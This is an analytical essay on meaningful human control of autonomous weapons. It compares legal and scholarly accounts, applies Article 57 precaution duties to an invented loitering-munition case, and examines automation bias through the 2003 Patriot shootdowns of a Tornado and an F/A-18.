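Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to search a district ten kilometres across for rocket launchers of a certain type. The commander has intelligence that some are there, but does not know where. A main road with cars, lorries and buses runs through the district. The munition recognises launchers by their shape, searches for up to two hours and dives at the first match without needing approval. An operator watches its camera feed and has a few seconds to abort the dive, unless the enemy has jammed the link. The force has tested the munition and trained the operator well.

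Horowitz and Scharre's components would probably permit this. The commander makes a conscious decision, knows the weapon and the type of target, and knows that the road is there. It is doubtful whether the commander knows enough about the next two hours to ensure that an attack will be lawful. If launchers usually stay well away from the traffic, the commander may know enough.

Roff and Moyes's conditions count against the launch, since the long search and the large area both reduce control. Moyes also argues that a person must make a legal judgement about a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. Nobody has made that judgement about whichever launcher the munition finds. The operator's power to abort partly makes up for this, but the operator loses that power when the enemy jams the link.

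For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the main question is whether the system would hold fire if a bus stopped next to a launcher. The munition searches only for launchers, so it would dive anyway. The system as a whole tracks the reason to hold fire only if the link is working and the operator notices the bus in time. The tracing condition is less of a problem, because the commander understands the weapon and knows who will answer for it.

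Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the launch. The munition operates at level 4 while the link works and at level 5 when it does not. They allow level 4 only for defence, and this loitering munition is on an offensive mission near civilians.

| Account | Verdict on the launch | What would make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably too little control | A shorter search, a smaller area and a dependable way to intervene |
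| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably acceptable | Already acceptable if the commander knows enough about the traffic |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not acceptable while the munition ignores nearby civilians | Any dependable means of holding fire, human or automatic |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Forbidden | A person who chooses each target with adequate information, or an agreed exception |

The accounts also differ if engineers add software that reliably stops the dive whenever another vehicle is close to the launcher. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main objection would then disappear, even if the link failed. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object, because nobody has decided to attack this launcher.

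Most people would say that a human is in control if the operator has to approve each dive. Amoroso and Tamburrini class this as only level 3, which they do not allow for targets that appear unexpectedly among civilians. Roff and Moyes would want to know what the operator can see and understand before approving.

The commander could also shorten the search to ten minutes over a field that a drone has just filmed. This would do much to meet Roff and Moyes's conditions and would largely remove Horowitz and Scharre's doubt about information. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it only if the field and the time were so limited that the commander had in effect chosen the target.

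The accounts therefore disagree mainly about when a person has to exercise control. Horowitz and Scharre look mostly at the decision to launch, and Amoroso and Tamburrini at the last human decision before the strike. The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and targets are closest to Roff and Moyes's approach.

### What governments say instead

The United States' 2012 directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not use Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards, so the two-hour search could satisfy the directive's general standard. Because this standard is about design, it does not itself require anyone to use good judgment in a particular attack.

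The directive also contained stricter policies. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, the 2012 version accepted supervised autonomy for defending crewed sites and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as the weapon did not select humans as targets. It otherwise allowed autonomous targeting only for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a similar approach, but they want other states to agree to any exceptions, whereas the directive let senior officials authorise them alone.

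Britain has changed its wording. In 2013 it promised that weapons would always be under human control. It then called working definitions of LAWS and of human control "an essential first step" for the 2017 CCW talks, according to Article 36's *UK government*. In 2018 it told the CCW talks that human control of weapons was an "absolute guarantee" of human oversight, authority and accountability.

In its 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, however, the government wrote of "context-appropriate human involvement" and considered it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without it. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a reaction from members of the British campaign against such weapons, welcomed the recognition of a limit but complained that the policy lacked detail. "Involvement" is weaker than "control" in ordinary English. A person who presses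 a button whenever a light comes on is involved, so only the qualifier "context-appropriate" can exclude that case.

Other powers were no more specific in 2018. France described the use of force as an inherent responsibility of human command, and Russia said it did not doubt the need for human control over the machine. China thought "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" were both rather general and needed clarification.

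Article 36 thinks that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would not help, since each would still leave open how much control is enough. It prefers "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests human significance, not merely a procedure. The group is right about the adjectives, but it says less about the nouns, and a government that accepts "judgment" or "involvement" in place of "control" has made a different promise.

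### Control by an organisation

Merel Ekelhof objects that the debate has paid too little attention to how armed forces work. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* she writes that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Her studies of targeting suggest that control is spread across an organisation, with many people developing, checking and approving a target, and that the person who releases the weapon may contribute fairly little. The aircrew sent to bomb a suspected ammunition store, for instance, did not assess the intelligence and may know the target mainly as a set of coordinates. If meaningful control required one operator to understand everything, many ordinary air strikes would lack it.

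The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach rests on a similar view. Under it, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, even if the weapon later selects a target by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for targets that planners already know about and can locate. It does not work well for targets that appear unexpectedly, because the planners cannot react to what happens after launch. In the invented case, headquarters staff may have studied the district, but they cannot know that a bus will stop beside a launcher an hour later.

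The other accounts can accept much of Ekelhof's point. Roff and Moyes include control before, during and after the use of a weapon, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the responsible person to be a designer. Moyes usefully adds that different people and machines may supply the information about the objective, the weapon and the surroundings, but it must all come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. An organisation would fail this test if nobody in it could assess the whole attack, however many people each knew one part.

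### Agreement on a vague phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" has succeeded partly because it is vague. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that states and campaigners could unite behind it because they had not settled what it requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite her on this "constructive ambiguity". She saw advantages in an imprecise standard, which can win broad support and adapt to new technology. But she thought it needed a minimum content so that nobody could use it to weaken existing protections in humanitarian law.

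Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that appears to solve a problem, and could lead to bad policy if states put it into an agreement. Article 36 replies to such criticism that the phrase was always meant to structure a debate, and that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the control they require.

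This is a fair defence of a slogan for opening negotiations, but a weaker defence of a rule. Once states adopt a rule, each can apply the vague word to its own weapons. One state could launch the munition over the busy road and argue that its control was meaningful because its commander was well informed, while its neighbour regarded the same launch as a violation. Crootof's minimum would not resolve this, since the two states could also disagree about what existing law requires.

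### Control as a means

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of the purpose of meaningful human control. In the first, it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. In the second, it is a separate legal requirement, so a weapon without it would be illegal even if it could comply with every existing rule.

The United States takes a version of the first view. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, it says that no fixed, "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgment suits every context, and it treats autonomy as a way to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, control is useful insofar as it produces the intended result. A missile that steers itself may hit the right building more often than one steered by a tired operator, even though a person controls less of the first missile's flight.

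This view has some merit. In the invented case, software that prevents the weapon from diving near other vehicles may protect the bus better than an operator with a few seconds to abort. A rule that required the operator but not the software would protect the passengers poorly.

Supporters of a separate requirement reply that lawful results are not all that matters. Horowitz and Scharre report concerns that no human would be responsible for some errors, and that people ought to make certain moral judgements even if a machine could reach the same answer. They also mention weapons that are lawful when they work properly but could attack many wrong targets when they fail. Better testing could reduce that last danger without a separate requirement, so the case for one depends more on responsibility and moral judgement.

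Article 36 also makes an argument that applies even to people who care only about existing law. Commanders make legal judgements about an attack, which may include several strikes. As weapons become able to search for longer and over wider areas, commanders may treat more and more strikes as a single attack. If a commander sent forty munitions over a whole province for a day and called this one attack, a single judgement in the morning would cover forty strikes in places the commander knows very little about.

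The US phrase would not clearly prevent this, because somebody did exercise judgment and the phrase does not define "appropriate". Control over individual attacks is a better safeguard, but only if states also agree on how large an attack may be.

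## Which decisions does the law of armed conflict leave to a person?

No treaty lists the targeting decisions that only a person may make. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 comes closest, setting out the precautions an attacker must take and addressing several of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Few people dispute that human beings decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon system and answer for what it does. The disagreement is over how much of the legal assessment they may leave to the weapon, such as establishing that a vehicle its sensor detects is a military objective.

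### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. Queguiner, who drew up an inventory of the precautions an attacker must take, used the article as the primary source. As the ICRC summarises it, an attacker must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid harm to civilians, or at least minimise it
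- do everything feasible to assess whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which is the test of proportionality
- call off or suspend an attack on learning that the target is not a military objective or that civilians would suffer excessive harm
- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it
- choose the least dangerous target for civilians where several would offer a similar military advantage.

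"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander may therefore consider the risk to soldiers sent to gather more information, or other urgent demands on a surveillance drone. According to Sari, an earlier draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives, but the states negotiating the protocol rejected this as unrealistic. A commander who does everything feasible and still hits a civilian lorry has not breached the duty to verify.

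During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically take these precautions. Most states now take a wider view. Under the British military manual, the responsibility applies to anyone with any discretion in how to carry out the attack, including "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". A speaker at a roundtable in Sanremo similarly tied the duty to authority and practical capability, and saw no reason in the treaty text to confine it to higher ranks (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021).

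Under the British test, the duty covers anyone who activates an AWS and has some choice about where or when to do so. It also covers the staff who decide what the weapon should look for. An engineer who set the weapon's recognition threshold years earlier is a harder case, because that setting affects every later strike but the engineer did not plan any of them. The officer who accepts the setting for a particular mission fits the wording of Article 57 better.

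### The four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts:

- Gathering information about the possible target and its circumstances.
- Judging how reliable that information is.
- Classifying the object in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective and whether any other rule protects it.
- Fixing on the particular object, which means confirming that the thing the force is about to strike is the thing it has verified.

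NATO's procedures spread these parts over several stages and people, and Sari concludes that the duty is complete only at the last stage, when the aircrew positively identifies the target.

Sari's argument about AWS depends mostly on the fourth part. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean specific people and objects, not a category. International courts have taken a similar approach. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and were not satisfied by the claim that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges refused to accept that the general character of the zones made attacks there lawful.

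These cases are good evidence that specifying a category of target or an area is not enough. However, they concerned attacks by people using ordinary weapons, and the courts judged those attacks afterwards. The cases do not establish whether a machine may select the particular object to attack, or whether a commander can fulfil the duty before the weapon has found that object.

The duty also continues over time. The British manual gives the example of a building that stops being a military objective when the headquarters inside it moves out, and it tells commanders to constantly review their target lists. Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty.

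### How the Harpy and the SPICE-250 divide the work

Sari applies the four parts to the Harpy, which searches for enemy radars by their signals, and to the wider version of the SPICE-250 that Sari imagined, which would search for several types of vehicle by their appearance. The table adds the real SPICE-250 in its standard use, where the pilot assigns a target before release.

| Part of the duty | Harpy | SPICE-250, standard use | SPICE-250, imagined wider version |
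|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of signals; the weapon detects signals in the area | People, before release; the sensor adds images during the approach | People study the types of target; the weapon searches for particular vehicles |
| Judging reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each signal against it | People, except for the final image match | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each vehicle against it |
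| Classifying in law | People, for the whole category, before launch | People, for the assigned target | People, for each category, before launch |
| Fixing on the object | The weapon | The pilot; the software finds the same object again | The weapon, which also tracks the object until impact |

For both of the weapons that search for their own targets, people decide the legal classification and the machine fixes on the object. Sari nevertheless considers the Harpy's share of the duty modest, because a matching signal leaves little doubt that the weapon has found an air defence radar. The Harpy also dives at once, so it does not have to track one radar among several for long.

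The imagined SPICE-250 would have to rely on appearance, which is weaker evidence than a radar signal, and follow the right vehicle between detection and impact. If the software could change its own target profiles or lower the required certainty during a mission, it might in effect change the legal classification that people had made and attack a category of target they had not approved.

### Ten launchers and a thousand lorries

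Correct legal classification is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a district contains 10 enemy rocket launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. A searching weapon recognises 95% of the launchers it sees and mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers. If it examines each vehicle once, it will on average identify 9.5 launchers correctly and mistake 10 lorries for launchers. About half of its matches are therefore lorries, despite its low error rates.

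The share of matches that are really launchers is:

(launchers × recognition rate) ÷ (launchers × recognition rate + lorries × mistake rate)

Changing either the district or the software can change the result a great deal.

| Case | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Only 100 lorries | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| The launchers have left | 0 | 10 | 0% |
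| Stricter setting: 80% of launchers, 0.1% of lorries | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Better software: 95% of launchers, 0.01% of lorries | 9.5 | 0.1 | 99% |

A weapon that circles for two hours may also see the same lorry many times. If it looked at each vehicle 10 times, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake each time, it would mistake about 96 lorries for launchers at least once. But the mistakes would probably not be independent. The software might always misread one type of lorry with a crane on the back and never misread any other. The average error rate from a test would then be a poor guide to a district where that type was common.

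People made the legal classification correctly in all of these cases, since rocket launchers are military objectives. The difficulty is judging reliability. A weapon can test whether an image resembles its profile closely enough, but the chance that the object is a launcher also depends on how many launchers and lorries are in the district, so a threshold that is safe to use in an empty desert could be reckless to use on a busy road. The people who plan the attack may know these numbers from intelligence, but the weapon may not have them.

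States disagree about how much certainty an attacker needs. Sari collects several standards:

- The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol requires planners to seek more information even if there is only slight doubt, which many lawyers consider unrealistic.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
- Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial.
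- The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out attacks based on mere speculation.

The original case narrowly fails the Norwegian test and clearly fails the French and Spanish one. At 90%, the weapon would easily pass the Norwegian test, but one match in ten would still be a civilian lorry, and few people would call that a slight doubt. Instead of setting a fixed figure, Sari would let the necessary certainty depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. This is sensible for a commander who judges one target at a time, but for an AWS, someone has to turn it into a setting before launch, when the importance of each target and the danger around it may be unknown.

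### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks, but argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that this "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Its reasoning is partly practical. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but may lose that protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. The two thefts could look identical to a sensor because the difference depends on intention and context.

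An autonomous weapon system by definition acts without human intervention after activation, so the ICRC concludes that people must make their legal assessments before activating it. They must consider every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area of operation while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Their information must be current up to the launch, and they must keep collecting it during the attack as far as feasible. The ICRC adds that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own.

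To make this timing fit the law, the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. It compares this with the treatment of mines under Amended Protocol II of the CCW, which applies several rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when somebody steps on it. The comparison is reasonable, but states have not agreed on when an autonomous attack begins. Sari reports that SIPRI researchers have suggested the relevant moment could also be when the weapon identifies a possible target or selects one.

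The ICRC's method works well for the Harpy if no radar of the same type in the area belongs to a neutral state. Anything that matches is then very likely to be a lawful target, and a person can judge this before launch. The method works badly for the district with 1,000 lorries. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. The launch in the original case would clearly be unlawful by this standard, but the case with better software is less clear because the ICRC does not say how small the risk of a wrong match has to be.

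The ICRC requires users to "ensure" that all possible strikes will be lawful. If "ensure" means guarantee, this is stricter than Article 57's duty to verify, since the drafters of that article rejected the word "ensure". The ICRC bases this requirement on the separate rule that attackers may direct attacks only at military objectives, and makes it less strict by asking users to assess only foreseeable changes. Even so, a commander cannot foresee every vehicle on a public road, so in practice the standard permits autonomous weapon systems mainly in places where little is likely to change.

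### Complying through how people use the weapon

The United States sees less need for special rules about delegation. In its April 2015 statement to the CCW, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, it said that no specific provision of IHL prohibits or restricts autonomy that helps to operate a weapon. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it argued that IHL already provides the prohibitions and regulations that apply to autonomous weapon systems, and that states should spell out how to implement them.

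The American argument makes most sense if the law binds people and not weapons. A missile has no legal duties, so it need not understand what a military objective is, as long as a person can use it lawfully. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, the United States says that weapons that do what commanders intend can "effectuate their intentions" to comply with the law of war. On this view, a commander could comply by choosing a suitable weapon, testing it, limiting its area and settings, and launching it only where the likely results are lawful.

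Autonomy can be used to attack targets that nobody has found yet. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists three ways to use autonomy: to strike a chosen target more accurately, to inform a person's decision about targets, and to select and engage specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. The Harpy is an example of the third.

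The American view explains ordinary practice better than the claim that every legal step needs a human mind. When a ship's crew switches on a Phalanx gun, nobody expects the gun to make legal judgments. But the view does not settle how well a commander must understand what a weapon will do. In the original case, the weapon hits lorries about half the time, and the commander's intention to hit launchers does not make that launch lawful.

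The ICRC also says that law binds people, but the two positions differ on what those people may rely on. A US commander could argue that a well-tested weapon is part of how a person verifies targets. The ICRC says that a technical feature, such as a sensor-based fuse, does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that a person must judge whether it is good enough for the particular attack. If the commander makes that judgement carefully, the two views may lead to much the same result. The harder case is a weapon that performs well on average but may strike in circumstances the commander has not considered.

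### Why verification may continue after activation

Sari argues that a person cannot complete verification when activating a weapon that searches for its target. That person can classify launchers as military objectives, but cannot identify the particular object to be attacked because the weapon has not found one yet. The duty to verify therefore cannot be fully met until the weapon selects an object.

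Sari argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who holds that a machine may never perform a legal assessment. If people must complete verification before activation, and they cannot, then no AWS can be lawful. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, reach this conclusion. The ICRC and most states do not, so Sari thinks they should give up their claim and accept that a machine may perform part of the duty if it can do so as well as the law requires of people.

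The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because the ICRC could reply that matching an object to a profile is one of the technical tasks it allows machines to perform, and that a person makes the legal judgement earlier, by concluding that everything likely to match will be a lawful target. Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical from the legal, since collecting information and checking its reliability are both parts of the legal duty. The separation seems workable for the Harpy, but it fails when a match leaves the legal question open, as it does for a lorry that may be carrying troops.

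Article 57 requires only what is feasible, so one could also reply that if nobody can check the target after launch, the commander has done everything feasible by then. But this would reward a force for choosing a weapon it cannot supervise. The ICRC's argument that a commander may have to choose another weapon, so that a person can intervene, would prevent this.

Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification to people. One argument is that "ceux qui", the French equivalent of "those who", is not confined to human beings. This is weak, since it would be strange to say that a missile plans an attack. The better argument is that the law specifies who must verify the target but not which tools they may use, and people already use instruments such as radar to carry out their duties.

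Some scholars object that certain rules presuppose a human mind. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Damian Copeland argues that "doubt" clearly refers to human thought. Sari answers that a machine can follow the rule without feeling doubt, by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That is right if the confidence score reflects the real chance of a mistake, but it may not. In the launcher example, the score can be the same in a district with 100 lorries as in one with 1,000, even though the chance of a mistake differs.

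Sari's view also limits delegation. Sari concludes that, other things being equal, people must take part in verifying a target if it is feasible for them to do so and they would be more reliable than the machine. An operator with a working camera link and enough time could not leave verification to the software. But if human involvement would slow the attack so much that its military advantage disappeared, the force could delegate all four parts, provided that the machine could verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighed any likely harm to civilians. Sari's answer therefore depends on technology and circumstances, whereas the ICRC's principle would remain the same however good the software became.

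The GGE's draft of June 2026 can support either side. It required forces to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, including "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari explains that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must be answerable for how the force makes those assessments. The draft also stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, which is consistent with both readings.

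### When people must judge proportionality

The timing of verification also affects how the rule of proportionality applies, because the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage vary from launcher to launcher. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire may bring a greater military advantage than destroying one in a repair yard, and striking one beside a clinic may endanger more civilians than striking one in a field.

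Sari argues that the rule comes into play only when there is a specific target. If an AWS selects the target, people cannot complete the assessment at activation. The same applies to other precautions that depend on the target, including the choice of the least dangerous one. This does not release anyone from the rule, and Sari sees three ways to comply with it after launch:

- The weapon sends its sensor data to a person, who makes the assessment. This would slow the attack and would require a working link.
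- The weapon makes the assessment. Hardly anyone thinks that current software can make the necessary value judgements.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This needs less sophisticated software but makes the weapon much less useful, and avoiding all civilian objects may be harder than avoiding civilians.

The third option still requires the weapon to recognise civilians and civilian objects reliably. In the launcher example, software that misidentifies lorries as launchers could also fail to identify a lorry next to a real launcher as civilian.

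The ICRC agrees that users cannot assess a future strike in specific terms, but concludes that they must assess the proportionality of every possible strike before activation. This assessment includes indirect harm, such as the effects on a hospital if the strike cuts its electricity. Suppose a launcher could be in any of ten places with equal probability. Nine are empty of civilians, but twenty people are sheltering at the tenth. If a strike there would kill all twenty, the expected harm is two deaths, which a commander might consider proportionate. Under the ICRC's approach, a strike on the tenth place has to be proportionate by itself. The commander could exclude that place from the search area and still launch the weapon.

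The ICRC's approach is better here because an average could be acceptable even if it included a strike that the rule should prevent. Postponing the whole question until the weapon has found a target also seems wrong. The rule prohibits launching attacks whose expected harm is excessive, and people can form expectations about targets they have not yet found. But Sari is right that an early assessment may be incomplete. People should assess what they can before launch, and the force needs some way to respond to what they could not know.

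Several states, including Australia, France and Britain, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts a version of this when strikes are part of the same larger attack. For example, a force that sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an attack on an enemy's air defence system may consider what each strike contributes to that attack. Unconnected strikes need separate assessments, even if the same weapon carries them out. A commander therefore could not justify a harmful strike in one town by the advantage of an unrelated strike in another.

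### The last chance to cancel or suspend

Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful, but it does not specify who must call it off. According to Sari, the ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft protocol distinguished those who launch an attack from those who plan it, because the planners' information may be wrong and circumstances may have changed. In remarks published by IIHL, the speaker described precautions as a continuous obligation that sometimes extends into the attack.

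With an AWS, it matters to whom something has to become apparent before there is a duty to cancel the attack. If the weapon's camera shows a bus beside the target but nobody receives the image, a force could argue that it had no such duty. It would then have a perverse reason to prefer weapons without a data link.

The ICRC tries to prevent this through the choice and design of weapons. A commander may sometimes have to choose an AWS that a person can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can stop. If nobody can supervise the weapon, the self-destruction mechanism that the ICRC asks for can keep it from remaining dangerous for days, but it may not protect a bus that arrives ten seconds before impact.

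A weapon can sometimes cancel an attack by itself. The Harpy breaks off if its target radar stops emitting, but that test alone would not stop the attack if an ambulance pulled up beside a radar that was still emitting. A weapon can automatically cancel an attack only for the reasons people have programmed into it. A person watching through a camera might recognise a danger that nobody had listed, but could intervene only if the link worked and there was enough time to react.

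A force that plans to strike a known building can sometimes warn the people nearby, but someone who sends an AWS to search a district may not know whom to warn. A warning to the whole district might be too vague to help. The ICRC therefore considers the need to give an effective warning a possible reason to choose another weapon.

### States outside the protocol

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 does not bind them as a treaty rule. They are still bound by customary international law, which develops from general state practice that states accept as law. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the precautions in Article 57 as Rules 15 to 21. In its casebook outline, the ICRC matches the duty to verify targets with Rule 16 and the duty to cancel an attack with Rule 19. The ICRC also says in the casebook that the customary rules on fighting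 apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

American practice is consistent with much of this. Sari notes that the first feasible precaution listed in the US Law of War Manual is a review of the accuracy and reliability of the information about a target. The main difference is that a customary rule has no single authoritative text, so an argument that depends on the exact words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" is weaker against a state that never accepted the treaty.

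Article 36 of the protocol, from which the British organisation takes its name, also requires its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC considers such reviews important for every state, including those that have not joined the protocol, and wants a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. The US Army has its own regulation on reviewing weapons. Reviewers can find that software often mistakes lorries for launchers, but they cannot establish how many lorries will be on a particular road on a given day.

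### Decisions by who may make them

In this table, "agreed to be human" means that the ICRC, the United States and Sari all leave the decision to people. "Commonly delegated" describes what armed forces already let weapons do.

| Decision | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to activate the weapon | Agreed to be human | A person starts the attack and answers for it |
| Which categories of object it may attack | Agreed to be human | People classify the categories before launch |
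| Where it may search and for how long | Agreed to be human | These limits determine which strikes are possible |
| Whether a match is reliable enough | Disputed | Sari would let a capable machine judge this; the ICRC wants people to judge whether the machine's process is sufficient |
| Whether the particular object is a military objective | Disputed | A match may settle this for a radar, but not for a lorry |
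| Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive | Disputed | Few people trust current software to judge this, but they disagree about whether a person must judge it before activation |
| Which of several lawful targets to attack | Disputed | The choice may affect civilians, although the Phalanx already ranks incoming threats |
| Whether to cancel or suspend the attack | Disputed | The ICRC wants people to be able to intervene; the Harpy can break off by itself for one reason |
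| Whether a sensor reading matches the target profile | Commonly delegated | Existing AWS do this after activation |
| How to track the target and steer towards it | Commonly delegated | Homing missiles also do this when a person has chosen the target |
| Exactly when to strike | Commonly delegated | The match or the target's movement determines the moment |

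## Does a person who approves each strike control it?

Someone who approves a strike controls it only if they would have refused a bad one. Air defence crews have several times approved attacks on friendly aircraft because a computer had misclassified them. The crews had the authority to refuse, but they had too little information or time, or were not in the habit of doubting the computer.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

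Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a mistaken target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Operators in the loop mainly risk errors of commission, while those on the loop mainly risk errors of omission.

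Making the machine more accurate does not remove the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, since someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely. A more accurate machine may still reduce the total number of mistakes, but the person will probably catch a smaller share of them.

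The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than human judgement. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

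Operators can also lose situational awareness, so that they no longer know what is happening around them or what the machine is doing. People who mostly watch are particularly at risk. The ICRC warns that taking back control can then be more dangerous than leaving the machine alone, as when a pilot who has lost track of an aircraft's state switches off the autopilot. It also describes a "moral buffer", where operators shift responsibility to the machine because they see it as a legitimate authority. Such an operator could doubt a recommendation and still approve it.

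### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot, an air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The software classified objects partly by how they flew, using broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower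 and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew did check, by sending the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. They got no answer because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. But the software also treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew was checking the software's conclusion against evidence the software had already used.

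Other checks might have identified the Tornado as friendly. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew to recognize the aircraft.

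The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. The Defense Department story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. This is consistent with the British findings. It is also more worrying than negligence would have been, because a trained crew with a screen, a minute to decide and the authority to hold fire killed two allies by following its rules.

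### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two different accounts of how this happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft's radar profile for that of a much faster missile.

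According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the army's review of the two cases. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had decided to keep launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that somebody could take a second look before it fired. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted to prepare for an attack, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

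In Central Command's account, people at three posts decided that they were facing a missile, but their agreement was weak confirmation because they relied on much the same evidence. Nobody decided to fire, according to Hawley. His version explains more, although it appeared over a decade later and he presents part of it as his own belief about what the crew knew. His version also suggests that an extra human step can fail if the people who use it do not understand what the machine will do next.

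Hawley reports that an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. But Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

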